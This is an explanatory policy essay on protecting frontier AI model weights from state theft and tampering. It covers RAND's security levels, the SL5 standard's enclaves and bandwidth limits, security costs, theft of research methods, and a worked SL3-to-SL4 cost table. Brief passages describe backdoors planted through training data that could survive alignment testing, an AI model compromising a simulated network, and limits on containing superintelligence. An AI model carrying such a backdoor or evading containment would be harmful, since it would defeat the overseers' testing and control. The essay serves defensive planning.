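Guarding weights gains the most time for models that nobody else will publish, and states have the most reason to steal those. Only SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, is meant to stop a capable state that makes the theft a top priority. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attempts.

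### What SL5 would require

The most detailed plan for getting there comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public. After an update in June, the standard had 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security.

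The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can directly access the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If every other defence fails, that limit should still keep the weights from getting out. Staff who need to move more data have to carry it on encrypted drives. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't log in and experiment there. They do that elsewhere on the isolated network.

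The buildings need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Only people vetted at the highest of five levels may enter without an escort, and always in pairs. The chips must protect the weights even from someone who controls the host computer or taps the cables between chips. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to protect their memory.

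Companies can't add these protections quickly. Chipmakers have to build security features into a design before production, which takes years. The first version of the standard therefore covers only work that companies must plan far ahead, so a company that met all 43 controls would still need many others. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

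That may be too late, given that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the task force, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, warns that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, guessed that the work was about three years late. Thiergart largely shares the pessimists' view that nothing can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks the security is still worth building because strong containment can give people time to look for better solutions.

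Because time is short, it makes sense for a company to start quick fixes and the slower work on buildings and chips at the same time. A company that begins with buildings and chips may have nothing in place by 2027, but if it makes only quick fixes and superintelligence arrives in 2032, it will have wasted the years it needed for the slower work. Within months, it can limit outgoing traffic, delete spare copies of the weights, cut the number of people with access and require two people to approve each use, all of which SL5 needs anyway. Meanwhile, other people can do most of the work of commissioning the buildings and negotiating with chipmakers.

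In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the American government build small pilot sites, which could be ready sooner. They could run models but not train them from scratch. A developer that discovers only after training how dangerous its model is could move it to such a site. That would help in the situation Christiano worries about, where a developer has a frightening model and wants to hold it back.

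### Whether anyone can keep a file from a determined state

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think nobody can protect AI systems from the best state hackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their reasons seriously but thinks weights are an exception, because they are enormous, while customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. Engineers can therefore build a channel with enough bandwidth for the answers but too little for the weights.

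How well this works depends on how many answers the model sends. An answer of a thousand tokens takes up about four kilobytes, so a two-terabyte file is as big as 500 million answers. A channel just wide enough for a research team's million answers a day would take more than a year to carry the file. A public service that sends a billion answers a day transmits twice the file's size in that time, and a thief might hide pieces of the file in that traffic. Brundage proposes allowing only approved types of query and response, up to a daily volume, and reviewing anything else.

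He aims to make stealing a model cost more than recreating it, which gets harder as models become more expensive to train. He puts the cost of the Stuxnet operation at about $1 billion and expects training runs to cost more than that soon, if they don't already. A thief could then match the Stuxnet budget and still spend less than training the model would cost.

Brundage also points out that companies protect some secrets that are in constant use, such as the cryptographic keys that secure websites. This precedent is encouraging but not very close, because a key is a short number that can stay inside one sealed device, while a large model has to run across many chips and its weights keep changing during training.

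A former security professional argued online that no set of measures could protect a file that is in use from a top-priority Chinese operation for two years. The writer thinks RAND left out a whole range of standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation it describes. The writer had often told organisations what it would take to provide the protection they had promised, and they refused to do it. Usually they then installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

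Past breaches give the sceptic some support. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, described in a 2024 talk how Chinese spies stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers. They also took 22 million records of people who had applied for American security clearances. The government had strong reasons to protect both. Ladish still called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science.

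The sceptic is probably right that no security will reliably stop states from stealing a model, but a buyer doesn't need that guarantee. If better security raises the chance of preventing theft for two years from 35% to 65%, it may be worth buying even though it will often fail.

The prediction that companies will refuse inconvenient security measures looks only partly right. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. These steps fall well short of an isolated network, but they are much more than token measures.

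Anthropic's promises are weaker. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but the company won't commit to meeting that standard alone. The policy also says the protection should hold against teams backed by top-tier states, but SL4 is supposed to stop only their routine operations. It would probably not be enough if one of those states made stealing the weights a top priority.

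### What the security costs

SL5 would make research slower and more awkward. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit on data leaving an enclave may make training one model across several sites infeasible. One speculative workaround is to exchange updates between sites once a day on physical drives. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart added that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff aren't citizens, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Strict compartments, in which people see only the research they need, would reduce productivity too much.

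There is a limit to how much security a company can take on alone. Brundage thinks a measure that halved its speed, or sent its researchers to a competitor, would be untenable. In 2024 Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that private firms won't pay for enough security because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. SL5 also needs some things that only a government can supply, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators.

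A philanthropic funder can't pay for all that but can make the later choice cheaper. Brundage would start with chips that keep weights encrypted while running models of realistic size, and free, well-documented designs that let staff work with a model without access to its weights. Nevo points out that developing such tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

Installing security measures often slows AI development, and people who judge control infeasible may count that as a benefit. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January wasn't satisfactory, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

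In Levin's example, security that made X's research a fifth slower would increase its time to superintelligence from eight months to ten. X would still finish well ahead of a thief with a fifth of its compute, but an American competitor might overtake it. According to Amodei, these companies are often only a few months apart. If one did overtake X, the slowdown would postpone superintelligence only by X's original lead over that competitor. Unlike other ways of slowing down, security also protects the company's property, so a board that would reject a pause might accept this delay.

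### Stealing the methods

A rival can also steal the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, draws on the judgement of 20 experts to identify 44 ways to do it. Six of these were not in RAND's earlier work on weights, including looking over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to talk. Even the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

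The study describes five levels of protection to match RAND's five classes of attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice and cost little. At the third level, companies divide research into formal compartments and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. At the fourth, employees work in soundproofed rooms without wireless internet, under strict rules about foreign travel. At the fifth, employees can't work remotely and might live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That last rule is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

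The experts disagreed about whether the higher security levels were worth the disruption. Most accepted both that strong security was needed and that it would be expensive, but they differed on which to stress. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of a company's research secrets would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

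Leaked methods make weight security less valuable against a rival with plenty of compute. Suppose the rival would need 18 months to match a model unaided, but only six if it had the methods. Once it has them, stealing the weights saves it six months instead of 18, so protecting the weights delays it only a third as long. A criminal group without large data centres can't do much with the methods, so keeping the weights from criminals is as valuable as it was before the leak.

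### Tampering with the model

An attacker might prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness it can exploit, and saves it for wartime. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for one. Thiergart argued in the talk that sabotage would remain a danger even if China caught up and no longer needed to steal American models. A covert saboteur could make a rival's research go gradually wrong, and the rival might not find out why.

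Limits on outgoing traffic don't stop an attacker who is sending something in. One route in is the training data, much of which comes from outside the company. Under the SL5 standard, companies must hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for attacks before using it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Insiders are another route, and Anthropic recommends guarding against misuse by everyone up to the chief executive.

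Tampering could also waste the time that weight security gains. A developer might spend that time testing a model's aims and training it to behave, and a well-hidden backdoor could survive both. Some measures, such as running only signed code and requiring two people for sensitive operations, protect against both theft and tampering.

### Attackers who use AI

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop, and AI is making attackers stronger. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no defenders watching it, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI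 model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027.

Under RAND's definition, SL3 should stop a criminal group with about ten experienced professionals and a budget of up to $1 million. At the median price in the test, the full $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. A laboratory that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet it with the same defences. A thief could also remove the safeguards from a strong stolen model and use it to try to steal the next one.

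Defenders have the same AI tools and can use them first. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei says AI is finding flaws on this scale across the industry. AI probably helps an attacker less with getting into a guarded building or swapping a chip, which is a reason to favour physical isolation over more software defences.

### Models that never go on sale

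Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders want to stop training new models.

An internal model has no outside customers who could misuse it or copy it by distillation, so security becomes the main barrier between the model and everyone else. A rival would also gain more by stealing it, since an equally capable open model is less likely to exist. But the model is easier to guard, because the company doesn't have to send answers to millions of people and can set a very low limit on outgoing traffic. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard with much the same case in mind, a laboratory close to fully automating AI research whose models are worth more for their internal work than for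 what customers pay.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The model still works with the company's staff and systems, and may help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before letting newly trained models that advance its capabilities do this work, so that researchers can examine them first.

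Perfect weight security would not stop a company from using an internal model to build superintelligence, and might help it do so unnoticed. Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For someone who expects control to fail, such disclosure matters at least as much as weight security.

### A worked choice

Consider a company at SL3 that is deciding whether to move to SL4. The probabilities are illustrative. Over two years, a state's routine operations have a 50% chance of stealing the weights at SL3 and a 10% chance at SL4. If the state makes the theft a top priority, the chances rise to 80% at SL3 and 60% at SL4. The company thinks it is equally likely to face either kind of effort, so its overall risk is 65% at SL3 and 35% at SL4.

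The company runs the higher risk until the upgrade is finished. The next table assumes that the risk at each security level is the same every month, and that the company keeps training better models, so a late theft gains the rival as much as an early one. A theft gains the rival six months if someone will soon publish an equally good model, and 18 months if nobody will. The months saved equal the reduction in risk multiplied by that gain.

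| When the company reaches SL4 | Chance of theft within two years | Months saved if an open equal follows in six months | Months saved if there is no open equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | None | None |
| After 18 months | 59% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| After 12 months | 52% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| After 6 months | 44% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Immediately | 35% | 1.8 | 5.4 |

A company that takes a year to reach SL4 gets less than half the benefit of having it from the start. Having it from the start would also help less if the state were certain to make the theft a top priority. It would cut the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 30, and would save only 3.6 months even for a model that no open model matches.

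Suppose SL4 slows the company's research by 10% from the day it takes effect. Over the full two years, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress. For a model that will soon have an open equal, the slowdown takes away more of the company's lead than preventing theft saves. For a model with no open equal, the company saves roughly twice what it loses, and it would still save more than it loses at a 15% slowdown. A head of security with a limited budget should therefore start with the models that the company hasn't released in any form, and put them on separate, better-guarded clusters.

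Someone who expects control to fail would count the 2.4-month delay as a gain, provided no competitor used the time to overtake the company that slowed down. One company can't ensure that alone. A legislator could come closer by requiring SL4 of every leading American developer at once, so that none would lose ground to the others.
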